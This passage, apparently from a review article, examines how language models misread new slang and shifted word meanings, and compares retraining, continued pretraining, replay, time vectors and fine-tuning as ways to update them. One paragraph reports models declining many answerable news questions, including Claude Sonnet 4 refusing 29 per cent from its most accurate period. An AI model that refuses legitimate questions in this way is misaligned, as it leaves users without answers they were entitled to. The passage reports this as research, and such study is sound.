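The models were much better at recognising open hostility than disguised hostility. Claude recognised 76 per cent of direct risks, such as overt bullying, but only 49 per cent of masked risks and 42 per cent of risks that arose because an expression had changed its meaning.

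These figures are rough. The models received each expression on its own, though its meaning often depends on the conversation around it. Mehta and Giunchiglia don't specify the versions of Claude and Gemini. They also marked the models' answers against interpretations that Gen Alpha users had validated, which favours the children in any comparison. According to 404 Media's *AI Models And Parents Don’t Understand ‘Let Him Cook’*, the 24 children were Mehta's friends. But these flaws probably don't account for the whole gap between 92 and 42 per cent.

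### Requests for help taken literally

Someone at risk may send a message only to a chatbot. Suppose a person in a bar tells a chatbot that a friend has ordered an angel shot, and asks what to do. A model that interprets "angel shot" as a cocktail would miss the friend's call for help.

Carpenter, Samori and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media*, tested a related problem, using tweets rather than requests for help. They asked GPT-4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 whether each tweet referred to opioid use. To imitate slang too new for any training text, they took 80 tweets about opioids and 80 that used the same ambiguous words innocently, and replaced each of those words with the name of a Pokémon. The models classified 90 to 100 per cent of the original tweets correctly. After the replacement, they missed an average of 41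 per cent of the opioid tweets but still raised very few false alarms.

A completely new word might mislead a model less than a Pokémon name, which already has a strong meaning and so resembles an old word with a new sense. But real new terms might also be harder, because the prompt in this test asked about opioids outright. A chatbot gets no such hint when a user asks an ordinary question about a drug by its new street name.

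The evidence on how chatbots respond to suicide risk is more about indirect language than new language. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) reviews tests of chatbots and finds that newer versions respond much better to explicit statements but still struggle with hints. In one study it covers, chatbots responded inappropriately at least 20 per cent of the time when a message only implied the risk. In another, researchers posed as a teenager who used a euphemism for suicide, and 30 per cent of the chatbots supported the plan, apparently because they didn't recognise the euphemism. New slang for distress would probably cause similar failures, but these studies didn't test it separately, and none of them examined real conversations between young people and chatbots.

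Unfamiliar language can also lead to false alarms. *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents* (Bloom, Treves and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o mini with a word list adapted to teenagers' language. Human coders had marked 749 of 171,468 phone entries by 22 teenagers as related to suicide. Both methods caught 86 per cent of the 749, but their precision scores imply about 1,150 false alarms from GPT-4o mini and about 490 from the word list.

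The model therefore caught teenagers' wording at least as well as the list did, but it was more likely to flag other messages by mistake. Even a correct match is weak evidence of danger. Staff examined everything the list had flagged in a larger group and judged that about 20 per cent of the suicide-related entries were jokes or exaggeration, while only about 15 per cent expressed the writer's own current and active suicidal thoughts or behaviour.

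### Old words for groups of people

Words for groups of people often change because members of the group ask for it. In 2021 Bender, Gebru and colleagues argued in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* that language models could hold such changes back, a risk they called "value-lock". Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues took up the argument later that year in *Ethical and Social Risks of Harm from Language Models*. It runs roughly as follows:

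1. A model learns from a fixed body of text, which records the wording and attitudes of the past. A movement that presses for new wording may leave little trace in it.
2. The model tends to reproduce the wording that is most common in that text.
3. Many people and products rely on the model, so the old wording spreads into new writing.
4. People take their norms partly from what they read, so the new wording catches on more slowly than it otherwise would.

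Just after pretraining, a model probably favours older wording. Suppose people wrote about a group at a steady rate for the 25 years before the training cutoff, and everyone adopted a new name for it five years before the cutoff. The old name would then appear four times as often as the new one in the training text. The imbalance would be smaller if people wrote more each year, and larger if they adopted the new name gradually.

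Bender and colleagues doubted that developers could afford to retrain models often enough to keep up. Later releases have weakened that part of the argument. Anthropic released three versions of Claude Fable between June and early December 2026, and the cutoff moved forward by five months. But frequent replacement does little to reduce the influence of older text. In the example above, after one more year of data, the old name would still appear more than three times as often as the new one.

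Post-training can override the majority wording, and may even overcorrect. Franzese and colleagues warn that models tuned to modern moderation policies tend to treat a word that is offensive today as if it had always been offensive. They designed their method around this tendency but did not measure it. If they are right, a chatbot's wording depends heavily on its developer's rules, which can also go out of date. A model could then still avoid or flag an insult that people have reclaimed, as many did with "queer".

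Users and developers can also tell a model which words to prefer. This should work for the terms they list, but broader instructions are less dependable. *Harmless to You, Hurtful to Me!* (2025), a study of language that young people find toxic, found that models did not judge this language well when given only a description of the task. Adding guidance about key features made the models too strict, and they often flagged harmless remarks that expressed an emotion or an opinion.

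Value lock differs from ordinary lag because it includes the claim that people absorb a model's wording and so change more slowly. The evidence on whether models influence human speech belongs with the discussion of frequent updates. The moderation studies above tested how models judge other people's words, so they don't show which name a current chatbot chooses for a group when nobody instructs it. A direct test would ask models to write about groups whose preferred names changed at known dates. For now, outdated wording is a plausible default that developers can correct once they notice it, and the claim that it slows social change is unproven.

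### Wrong meanings given without doubt

These errors would do less damage if models indicated when they were unsure. Pretraining rewards a plausible continuation whether or not the phrase has appeared in the training text before, so models have to learn to express uncertainty largely through post-training. Cui and colleagues describe a case where this failed. Qwen2.5 7B, whose training text stops in October 2023, was given a sentence containing a Chinese expression that arose from a televised gala in February 2024 and mocks people who scheme at their group's expense. The model made up a meaning for the expression and misjudged the sentence as a result.

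Pęzik and colleagues tested models on news questions and found that they differ widely in how often they decline to answer. On questions dated after the final drop in each model's accuracy, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 99 per cent of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 95 per cent and Grok-4 77 per cent. The larger Gemma 3 model declined 46 per cent of the time and the smaller one only 13 per cent. Caution has a drawback, since Claude Sonnet 4 also declined 29 per cent of questions from the period on which it was most accurate.

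A model that says it lacks information about recent news may not do so when a word's usage has changed. A question about a recent death or election usually names a person or event the model may not recognise, but a question about a familiar word, such as "What is ice?", gives no such clue. Pęzik and colleagues found a similar problem with questions that depended on recent news without mentioning it. They asked Llama 3.1 70B whether a certain level of lead in factory workers' blood called for action. The level matched an EU limit established in February 2024, about four months after the model's likely cutoff. The model relied on older, less protective US standards and expressed no uncertainty.

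The opioid study by Carpenter and colleagues offers some evidence about words, because the models could answer "unsure". One of the terms is both a nickname for fentanyl and the name of a make-up brand. The human annotator couldn't decide whether 40 of the tweets containing it were about opioids. Of the four models' 160 answers about those tweets, 148 were "not opioid-related" and seven were "unsure". Many of the 148 may have been correct, since most tweets with the term had nothing to do with drugs, but the models rarely expressed uncertainty.

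GPT-4 and GPT-5 were more cautious about a slang word for heroin that also means "to hit". The annotator was undecided about 102 tweets containing the word, and each model answered "unsure" for more than a third of them. How often a model expresses doubt evidently varies from word to word, so users can infer little from the absence of a warning.

### When newer text will not help

In the test by Mehta and Giunchiglia, parents and professional moderators recognised harmful uses about as poorly as the models did. The adults have no training cutoff but still missed much of the slang, presumably because they spend little time where children use it. The models may likewise have seen too little of children's writing, in which case training them on more of it would help more than a later cutoff.

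Grieve and colleagues argue that when training text under-represents a group, the model will predict that group's language less accurately and serve its members worse. This can happen even when the text is recent.

*A Domain-Agnostic Neurosymbolic Approach for Big Social Data Analysis* (2024), a study of mental health on social media during the pandemic, describes errors made by a system that relied mainly on American sources. The system interpreted the British "I'm totally gutted" as physical discomfort and classified the Australian "I'm devo", short for "devastated", as neutral. British people have used "gutted" to mean "very disappointed" for decades, so the age of the training text can't explain the first error.

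Mehta and Giunchiglia say that Llama and Phi models struggled with "doomscrolling" and "quarantini" because the words were absent from their training data. This is doubtful, since developers released the first of these models in 2023, about three years after the words became popular. The words may instead have been too rare in the training text. Mehta and Giunchiglia also report a 23 per cent higher rate of false alarms for expressions common among minority youth, but they don't explain how they obtained the figure, so it is weak evidence.

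Adding newer text from the same sources won't correct an imbalance between communities. Suppose a community wrote one in every thousand pages of a web crawl, and the developer doubles the crawl with newer pages from the same sites. The model then gets twice as many examples of that community's usage, which helps with words only its members use. But it also gets twice as many examples of everyone else's usage, so an ambiguous word will still tend to take the majority's meaning. Developers can check for this by testing the model on both the community's long-established expressions and its new ones. If the model fails on both, a later training cutoff alone is unlikely to solve the problem.

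## Retraining and continued pretraining on fresh text

If a model misreads a phrase because its training text is too old, developers can train it on newer text in two ways. Full retraining starts again from random weights, using the old text plus text written since. Continued pretraining gives the finished model more next-token training on the new text.

Full retraining lets the developer change everything, including the list of tokens and the balance between sources, but each new model repeats nearly all the work of the last one, and the training data still contains more old text than new. Continued pretraining takes less computation and lets the developer choose how much of the text is recent. Its main danger is catastrophic forgetting, because adjustments that improve the model's predictions of new text can worsen its predictions of older text.

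### Early tests of newer text

Making a model larger does not stop it from going out of date. In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) trained models on news and scientific abstracts up to September 2017 and tested them on text from 2018 and 2019. They compared these with models trained on the same amount of text, some of it from the test period. The outdated models had 6 to 16 per cent higher perplexity, depending on the dataset, and the gap was wider on later text. A model with 60 per cent more weights predicted text better overall, but its predictions worsened at about the same rate. By late 2019, it did worse on news than the smaller, more up-to-date model.

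Lazaridou and colleagues then tried dynamic evaluation, which trains a model on text as it arrives. The model first predicts an article, and the training program then adjusts the weights on that same article before moving on to the next. In its simplest form, the update is

$$\theta_{n+1} = \theta_n - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_n; x_n)$$

where $\theta_n$ stands for the weights before article $x_n$, $L$ is the prediction loss, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment. The researchers looked separately at 287 emerging words. These appeared at least 50 times in the test articles and were either absent from the training text or at least five times rarer there.

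| News text | Perplexity without updates | With dynamic evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| All words | 22.45 | 22.17 |
| Emerging words | 109.73 | 66.26 |
| Emerging words, first mention in an article | 694.95 | 357.40 |
| Emerging words, second mention, with the first still in the model's context | 75.95 | 44.21 |

Perplexity fell by 40 per cent on the emerging words but by only about 1 per cent overall. Because the overall figure barely reflects the improvement on emerging words, there is reason for caution about later studies, many of which report only overall perplexity. Several of the emerging words were names, such as "Ardern" and "Novichok", so the result is better evidence about news than about idioms.

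Dynamic evaluation is an early form of test-time training, in which a model's weights keep changing while it is in use. In principle this could remove most of the delay between updates, but Lazaridou and colleagues found that it made the model forget older text. Their model also had only 287 million weights and no post-training, so the experiment can't show whether an assistant would keep its trained behaviour through thousands of small updates. A public service that learned from everything it received would also learn from spam and abuse.

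A model's list of tokens can go out of date separately from its knowledge of how people use them. Amba Hombaiah, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic Language Models for Continuously Evolving Content*, studied both problems in tweets from 2013 to 2019. They took the 40,000 most common words of each year and measured the difference between two years' lists, $V_1$ and $V_2$, as

$$1 - \frac{|V_1 \cap V_2|}{|V_1 \cup V_2|}$$

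Between 2013 and 2019 this came to 37 per cent, which means that about 9,200 of the 40,000 words had dropped off the list.

Updating a model's tokens may help less than training it on new text, at least when predicting hashtags. In one of the tests, models had to predict which of 16 country hashtags belonged to a tweet from 2017. A model trained on tweets from 2016 scored 25 per cent lower than one trained on tweets from 2017. Retraining the 2017 model on 2017 tweets with a token list from 2013 lowered its score by only 6.6 per cent.

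The evidence on changes in meaning is weaker. Amba Hombaiah and colleagues compared the 1,000 words that most often appeared alongside certain hashtags in 2014 and in 2017. For "#usa" the list changed by 66 per cent, as tweets about the football World Cup gave way to tweets about politics. That looks like a change of topic rather than meaning, since the hashtag referred to the same country throughout.

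Their method for choosing training examples is more relevant to new senses. After each round of training, the program compared every token's embedding with its previous version and favoured tweets containing the tokens whose embeddings had changed most. On the 2014 hashtag task this raised the score from 0.58, with randomly chosen tweets, to 0.63. On the 2017 task the gain was only about 0.01, and on a test of offensive tweets it was within the margin of error. In *Improving Temporal Generalization of Pre-trained Language Models with Lexical Semantic Change*, Su, Tang and colleagues (2022) similarly concentrated the extra training on words whose meaning had changed. Such methods suit semantic neologisms because they don't depend on spelling, but they need enough examples of the new sense to change the embedding.

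Amba Hombaiah and colleagues found that each update took 77 per cent fewer training steps than training a new model, and that the updated models scored higher. The researchers attribute the higher scores to the updated models having seen more tweets in total. On the offensive-language test, a new model trained on 2019 tweets did no better than one trained on 2018 tweets, yet updating the 2018 model with 2019 tweets raised its score from 0.52 to about 0.61. Developers therefore can't assume that such a gain comes from newer language.

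Loureiro, Barbieri and colleagues (2022), in *TimeLMs*, tried to separate the benefit of newer text from the benefit of more text. They updated a Twitter model every quarter with 4.2 million new tweets and measured how well each version predicted hidden words. The version from early 2020 did 13.68 per cent worse on tweets from late 2021 than on tweets from its own quarter. To measure the effect of quantity alone, they gave the version from the third quarter of 2021 twice as many tweets from that quarter, which lowered its perplexity on fourth-quarter tweets from 4.565 to 4.534. Adding the same number of fourth-quarter tweets instead lowered it to 4.463. Roughly 70 per cent of the improvement therefore came from using newer tweets and the rest from using more of them.

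Frequent updates can also make a model follow passing topics. The versions from the second and third quarters of 2020 ranked "mask" first as the completion of "I keep forgetting to bring a ...". By the fourth quarter, "mask" had dropped out of the top three, behind "bag", "purse" and "charger", although people were still wearing masks.

### Combining updates by arithmetic

Instead of updating one model repeatedly, a developer can train several copies on different periods and combine them. Nylund, Gururangan and Smith (2023), in *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models*, trained copies of a model on text from single years or months and then subtracted the original weights:

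$$\tau_t = \theta_t - \theta_0$$

The result, a time vector, lists how training on period $t$ changed each weight. Anyone can add it back to the original model, in full or in part, without further training. An equal blend of the first and last years' vectors worked fairly well for the years between. On a test of political affiliation, it scored 0.78 for those years, compared with about 0.69 for either vector alone and 0.83 for models trained on the year being tested.

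Averaging yearly updates isn't enough to keep a general assistant current, because the assistant has to handle text from all periods at once. When Nylund and colleagues averaged the vectors for every year, the resulting model had a perplexity of 34.7 on news, worse than the 29.2 of a model trained on all the years together.

Time vectors might do more for a specialised tool, such as an abuse filter, when recent labelled examples are scarce. The developer would take the vector of a filter trained on old labelled posts, $\tau_{\text{filter}}$, and add the difference between the vectors for new and old unlabelled text:

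$$\tau_{\text{new filter}} \approx a\,\tau_{\text{filter}} + b\,\tau_{\text{new text}} - c\,\tau_{\text{old text}}$$

Nylund and colleagues improved older summarising and classification models in this way. However, they tried over 300 combinations of $a$, $b$ and $c$ for each target year and reported the best one, which probably makes the method look better than it is. Changing $a$ alone also helped on many tasks.

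They also found that word embeddings hold little of a model's information about a period. Putting the embeddings of a 2016 news model into a 2012 one slightly raised the 2012 model's perplexity on 2016 news, from 35.7 to 36.1. Replacing everything except the embeddings instead lowered it to 34.6. This is only suggestive, because parts from separately trained models may work poorly together, but it is consistent with the finding about token lists.

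### How much old text to mix in

The early studies used small models and mostly one kind of text. Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, tested continued pretraining on more than eleven years of general web pages:

1. They divided English text from Common Crawl into 114 monthly releases, dated May 2013 to July 2024.
2. They trained a model with 3 billion weights on 110 billion tokens from the first release.
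3. They continued training it on the other 113 releases in order, with the same number of tokens each month. In the larger runs this was about 2.9 billion.
4. They saved a version every month and tested about one a year on unseen pages from earlier, current and later months.

For comparison, they trained seven models from scratch, roughly one every two years. Each drew equally on all the months available at the time.

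The first choice in such a run is the learning rate. In ordinary pretraining it starts high and falls towards the end, so a finished model has been learning in very small steps. Li and colleagues raised the rate again at the start of each month and then lowered it. The best monthly peak was one-thirtieth of the original training peak, and higher peaks made the model worse on both old and new text. Lowering the peak from one month to the next reduced forgetting, but the model learned the newest text slightly less well.

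The second choice is replay, the practice of mixing older text into the update. At month $t$, with a budget of $B$ tokens, Li and colleagues took

$$\alpha_t B \ \text{ tokens from the current month and } \ \frac{(1-\alpha_t)B}{t-1} \ \text{ from each earlier month}$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the share of new text. They compared two main rules. With $\alpha_t = 1/t$, every month so far contributes equally, as in their full retraining. With $\alpha_t = 1/2$, half of each update is always new.

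The difference becomes very large after a few years. At month 100, the first rule gives the current month 1 per cent of the 2.9 billion tokens, or about 29 million. The second gives it about 1.46 billion. If a new phrase occurs once in every million tokens of that month's text, it appears in the training data about 29 times under the first rule and 1,460 times under the second. If the phrase stays equally common for a year, the totals rise to about 2,100 and 18,400, including replayed examples.

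When an old word gains a new sense, the ratio between examples of the two senses matters as well as the number of examples of the new one. Suppose the old sense occurs ten times per million tokens in every month, and the new sense occurs once per million starting in month 100. In that month, people use the old sense ten times as often as the new one. The update, however, contains 1,000 examples of the old sense for each example of the new one if $\alpha_t = 1/t$, and 20 if $\alpha_t = 1/2$. Replay thus protects the old sense but makes it look more common, relative to the new one, than it now is.

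The table compares each method's perplexity with that of the last retrained model, which was trained on text from every month. Lower figures are better.

| Method | Earlier months | Current month | Later months |
|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | +8.5% | −1.1% | +16% |
| Replay, $\alpha_t = 1/t$ | +0.1% | +4.5% | +18% |
| Replay, $\alpha_t = 1/2$ | +0.7% | +0.7% | +16% |
| Replay, $\alpha_t = 1/2$, with falling monthly peaks | −0.2% | +1.6% | +17% |
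| Retraining every two years or so | −0.3% | +3.8% | +18% |

The version with half new text and falling learning-rate peaks did about as well as the periodically retrained models on text from earlier months, and better on text from the current month. It used 440 billion tokens in total, while the seven retrained models together used 1.16 trillion, or 2.6 times as many. The retrained models did worse on the current month partly because each was up to two years old before it was replaced.

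The comparison is less favourable to continued pretraining than it first appears. No retrained model was trained on more than 220 billion tokens, whereas the updated model had been trained on 440 billion by the end. When Li and colleagues limited the updated model to 220 billion, it did worse than the retrained models on both earlier and current months. Continued pretraining saves compute by building on earlier training, so the saving depends on how often the developer would otherwise retrain. Training one fresh model in July 2024 would have required half as much compute as the whole series of updates, but users would have had no current model until then.

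The right amount of replay also depends on the subject. On the documentation of PyTorch, a programming library first released in 2016, a model updated without replay predicted current text about as well as the final retrained model. Perplexity was 3 per cent higher with $\alpha_t = 1/2$ and 13 per cent higher with $\alpha_t = 1/t$, because much of the replayed text was older than the library. Replay also hurt on Stack Overflow, a site for programming questions, but it helped on mathematics questions and on NumPy, an older library that earlier crawls cover well.

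Current slang is probably more like PyTorch, since old pages contain little of it and may contain misleading uses of the same words. Long-established idioms are probably closer to mathematics. A developer who wants a model to know both can't assume that the same share of replayed text will suit both.

This study's closest thing to a language test uses accepted answers from English Language & Usage, a question-and-answer site about grammar and word choice. Periodic retraining kept an advantage on current questions, with perplexity 3.8 per cent above that of the final retrained model, compared with 4.5 per cent for training without replay and 4.6 per cent for training with half new text. It had no such advantage on later questions. These results are thin evidence about new usage, because many questions on the site concern long-standing rules and expressions, and a model can predict most of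 an answer's words without knowing the word under discussion.

Li and colleagues also kept the same token list for all eleven years, so their results don't show whether adding new tokens would have helped the model learn new words.

### Updating released models

Developers rarely start from a model trained on a single month of text. Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, updated six finished, publicly downloadable models of 1 to 8 billion weights. The original training text ended in December 2023 for five of them and in August 2024 for the sixth, Gemma 3. The new text came from web crawls after those dates, up to June 2025. The researchers prepared two selections of pages that a filter rated educational, a strict one of 6 billion tokens and a looser one of 40 billion.

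They tested the models with true-or-false and multiple-choice questions that a program wrote from daily news. They scored the answers by Macro-F1, which calculates an $F_1$ score for each possible answer and averages them, so a model gains little by always answering "true". On questions about events after the cutoff, the average score rose by 0.043. Each model's average accuracy on 13 general benchmarks stayed within 0.01 of the original.

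The gains varied widely. The 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 gained 0.09 and Gemma 3 gained 0.07, while the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 gained 0.02 and the smallest Llama 3.2 lost 0.01. Öncel and colleagues suggest that a model is harder to update if it was trained on a lot of text for its size. The smallest Llama was trained on about 7,300 tokens per weight, and the larger OLMo 2 on only about 555. The pattern isn't statistically significant with six models, and Llama 3.1 doesn't fit it. If the pattern holds, the small, heavily trained models that companies like to keep in service for a long time would be harder to update.

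It is less clear how much of the average gain is new knowledge, because the models also improved by 0.027 on questions about events before their cutoffs. Öncel and colleagues attribute this to overlap between crawls, since only 30 to 40 per cent of the web addresses in each one are new and the rest expose the models to older pages again. But the models improved by 0.028 even on questions from articles published after the new training text ended.

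Another of their experiments supports the same conclusion. They updated a Llama 3.2 model in three rounds, each using text from the next half-year. The first round used only text from the first half of 2024, yet it raised the score on questions about the first half of 2025 from 0.507 to 0.566. This increase was 70 per cent of the gain from training on all three periods at once.

Background from 2024 helps a model guess what happened in 2025. The models may also have become better at answering this kind of question. Gemma 3's Macro-F1 on true-or-false questions about recent events rose by 11 points but its accuracy rose by only about 5, which suggests that part of the change came from a better balance between "true" and "false" answers. Subtracting the 0.028 from the 0.043 leaves 0.015 for specific recent facts, about as much as one model's score shifted when the researchers repeated its training.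 They also chose the learning rate for most models by test results, which tends to inflate the gains.

### Losses hidden inside a gain

A model's average can rise while it loses many answers it used to get right. Öncel and colleagues therefore counted, for each model, the questions that went from wrong to right and from right to wrong. These are the results for true-or-false questions, as percentages of all the questions in each group:

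| Model | Before cutoff: gained | Lost | Net | After cutoff: gained | Lost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 7 billion weights | 26.0 | 9.3 | +16.7 | 25.3 | 13.1 | +12.2 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 20.7 | 13.1 | +7.7 | 20.6 | 15.6 | +5.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.2 | 8.5 | −0.3 | 16.0 | 14.2 | +1.9 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 7.7 | 10.2 | −2.5 | 10.7 | 11.8 | −1.1 |

Llama 3.1 looks almost unchanged on recent events if one sees only the net gain of 1.9 points, but its answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse on 30 per cent of the questions. Across 191 versions of the six models, the share of answers lost was roughly

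$$\text{lost} \approx 0.6 \times \text{gained} + 2.5$$

in percentage points, so no setting produced large gains without substantial losses.

Öncel and colleagues interpret the losses as forgetting, on the theory that a network stores many facts in the same weights, so learning some disturbs others. But some of the losses must come from guessing. A model that guessed at random before and after an update would change a quarter of its true-or-false answers from wrong to right and another quarter from right to wrong without learning or forgetting anything. Losses were smaller on the multiple-choice questions, between 1 and 12 per cent, but those answers also include guesses. Researchers could get a better count by asking each question several times, in different words, and including only the answers that the model gave consistently.

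Vocabulary evaluations should check individual words as well as the average score. An update that teaches a model the electric-car sense of "ice" could make it worse at handling some other word, even if the average rises.

These results seem to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding of serious forgetting without replay, but the two teams measured different things. Li and colleagues tracked how well a model predicted whole web pages from up to a decade earlier, whereas Öncel and colleagues asked about news from 2020 onwards after an update covering about 16 months. Li and colleagues also found that leaving out replay did little harm to predictions of the names in Wikipedia articles. Facts that later pages repeat may be easier to keep than the style and vocabulary of old pages, which later pages don't repeat.

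### Settings, adapters and post-training

The larger selection of text brought little benefit. Öncel and colleagues compared selections of 6 billion and 40 billion tokens on three models, and only the small OLMo 2 scored higher with the larger one, by 0.02. In the two models they tracked, scores stopped improving within the first third of training, which favours short, regular updates. In Gemma 3, the best learning rate for news questions was about a tenth of the best rate for general benchmarks.

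Developers can also make such updates with LoRA, which trains two narrow matrices for each large one and adds their product to it. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights, while a rank-128 LoRA update to it has about 1 million. On one Llama 3.2 model, full training raised the score for recent events from 0.484 to 0.540, and LoRA reached 0.525 at rank 128 and 0.534 at rank 256. LoRA took as long as full training but needed less memory, and the developer can undo the update by removing the added matrices.

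These results are for models before post-training, but users mostly talk to assistants, which have been post-trained. Öncel and colleagues gave original and updated models the same post-training. After training on example answers, the updated OLMo 2 answered 57 per cent of the true-or-false questions about recent events correctly, compared with 52 per cent for the original. Further training on preferences raised the updated OLMo 2 to 59 per cent but slightly reduced the gains of the updated Llama 3.1. Two models are too few to show which result is typical. In either case, the developer has to repeat the post-training after each update, which further delays the benefit to users.

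### What the filter may remove

None of these tests measured whether a model could explain or use a recent idiom, and the training text of Öncel and colleagues may have contained few of them. Their filter favours pages that help a reader learn a topic over commercial and entertainment pages. Much new slang first appears in jokes, fan discussions and comments about games or videos, so the filter probably removes a lot of it, though they did not measure this.

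The filter could help or hurt learning. It might keep pages that explain "angel shot", which probably teach a model more than passing mentions do. But those pages show less of how people use the phrase, including whom they say it to and in what tone.

The finding that 6 billion tokens are nearly as good as 40 billion may not apply to words either. A small selection of text is likely to cover a major news event, but leaving out six-sevenths of the text could remove every use of a rare phrase. In the Korean tests by Kim and colleagues, models did better on words with more mentions, which suggests that quantity matters more for vocabulary than for major events.

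Dated lists of new words would let a developer check whether filtering the training text affects how well a model learns them. The developer could update one copy of a model on filtered text and another on an equal amount of unfiltered text from the same months, then ask both to define words that appeared during those months. The test should include new senses of old words and use them in ordinary requests, with no hint that they are slang. It should also include words that appeared after the new text ended. Any improvement on these later words would come from better guessing, so the developer could subtract it from the improvement on words the text did contain.

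## What fine-tuning teaches a model about a new usage

Continued pretraining leaves the frequency of a new phrase in the training text to chance. Fine-tuning trains a finished model on a small, chosen set of examples, so a developer can write fifty sentences about "angel shot" and train on those. The model will usually learn to reproduce what the examples contain, but it is much less likely to learn uses they leave out, so most of the work is choosing the examples.

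### How the training works

To fine-tune an assistant, a developer prepares prompts paired with answers. For example, a prompt might ask what an angel shot is, with an answer that defines it. The loss is the same as in pretraining, but the training program usually computes it only on the answer's tokens.

Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025), in *New News*, used this format to teach models invented news items. Each prompt was a request about a topic, such as "Tell me more about", and the answer stated the news. They had first tried training on the text of the news alone, which worked even less well.

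This loss makes fine-tuning efficient but narrow. At each step the model gives every possible token a score and turns the scores into probabilities. If the correct token has probability $p$, training pushes its score up in proportion to $1 - p$. The push is strong when the token is unlikely and almost disappears as $p$ approaches 1. Suppose a definition has 12 tokens, and a few dozen examples raise the probability of each from 0.2 to 0.9. The probability of the whole definition then rises from about four in a billion to 28 per cent. After that, the examples teach the model very little, even if it still misreads the phrase everywhere else.

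In pretraining, a model practices both predicting a common word from the surrounding text and predicting the surrounding text from the word. Fine-tuning on fifty question-and-answer pairs that all ask for a definition gives it practice at only one of these tasks.

The developer can let the program change every weight or use LoRA, which replaces each chosen weight matrix $W$ with

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

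Here $W$ stays fixed, $B$ has only $r$ columns, $A$ has only $r$ rows, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025), which includes experiments on making a model give short answers, used $r = 8$ and $\alpha = 16$. It changed two matrices in each attention layer, the part of the network that combines information from different tokens. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, this means training about 66,000 numbers, or 0.4 per cent as many as the matrix contains.

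A change this small can still store a few new phrases. The matrix $A$ can learn to respond to "angel" and "shot" together, and $B$ can then shift the model's predictions towards danger and help. Limited capacity is therefore an unlikely reason for a model to learn a single phrase badly. More likely, the examples did not require the model to use the phrase in other ways.

### Four tests for one phrase

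A developer who wants to know what a model has learned about "angel shot" can test it in four ways, none of which should repeat the wording of a training example:

| Test | What the model gets | What it should produce |
|---|---|---|
| Define | The question "What is an angel shot?" | A coded order that tells a bartender the customer is not safe |
| Name | A description of such a code, with a request for its name | "Angel shot" |
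| Interpret | "Priya ordered an angel shot, and the barman walked her out through the kitchen." Why did he do that? | She had asked for help |
| Translate | The same sentence, for readers whose language has no such code | A version that makes the request for help clear |

Training on definitions alone prepares the model for the first test. It gives no direct practice at naming, because the phrase appears in the prompt, where the program computes no loss. The sentence about Priya looks nothing like the training prompts, and the barman and the order it mentions both favour the literal reading. To translate, the model must recognise the hidden meaning and then paraphrase it in another language.

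Even a strong model can pass one of these tests and fail another on the same word. *CIBuzzBench* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 3,001 Chinese internet expressions. One, "4000+", is a coded curse that wishes death on someone's whole family. GPT-5.5 explained it correctly, but picked "four thousand plus" when asked to choose the best English equivalent from four options, and classified the expression as harmless in a third task. GPT-4 showed a similar split in the translation test by Zheng and colleagues.

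### Learning a fact in one direction

The clearest evidence that defining and naming are separate comes from experiments on facts. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, invented celebrities and fine-tuned GPT-3 on statements about them. For one group of 30, the name always came first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For another group, the description came first. Each fact appeared in 30 different wordings. The researchers then asked new questions in both directions:

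| Order in training | Correct in the same direction (%) | Correct in the other direction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |

After training on statements that put the name first, the model gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random one. Larger models, more data and extra examples of other facts in both orders didn't help. Prompt tuning, which trains a few added vectors and leaves the model's weights unchanged, also failed, so the problem isn't limited to one method of fine-tuning. However, models could easily reverse a statement when it was in the prompt.

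The first row would apply to a model trained only on sentences that begin "An angel shot is". The model might define the phrase for someone who had already heard it but fail to suggest it to someone who asked how to call for help discreetly.

Later work has weakened the reversal curse but not removed it. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping the words of a name in their normal order. The models became far better at reversed questions. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) describes a mix of training examples that contains no reversed facts, yet a model with 1 billion weights trained on it scored 50 per cent on reversal tasks.

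For a short list of phrases, an easier solution is to write the examples in both orders. Preparing the data this carefully keeps the reversal curse from limiting what fine-tuning can teach about these phrases. Writing examples for interpretation and translation is harder, because nobody can list every sentence in which a phrase might appear.

### What training on slang changed

In *How do Language Models Generate Slang*, Wu and Sun (2025) tested whether fine-tuning a model on some slang helps it with other slang. They used LoRA to train copies of Llama-3-8B on sets of 1,000 entries, each with a term, a definition and an example sentence, and set aside a fifth of each set for validation. One set came from the human-written Online Slang Dictionary, and GPT-4o generated the others. In one test, the models chose which of four terms filled a gap. In another, they chose which of four definitions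 matched a term. In the third, they wrote a definition, which the researchers scored by its similarity in meaning to the dictionary's.

| Model | Chose the term (%) | Chose the definition (%) | Similarity of written definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, not fine-tuned | 89.1 | 91.0 | 0.471 |
| Trained on human slang | 88.2 | 91.4 | 0.500 |
| Trained on GPT-4o slang for dictionary definitions | 88.6 | 91.3 | 0.494 |
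| Trained on GPT-4o slang with its own definitions | 88.9 | 91.4 | 0.486 |
| GPT-4o, not fine-tuned | 95.9 | 98.9 | 0.520 |

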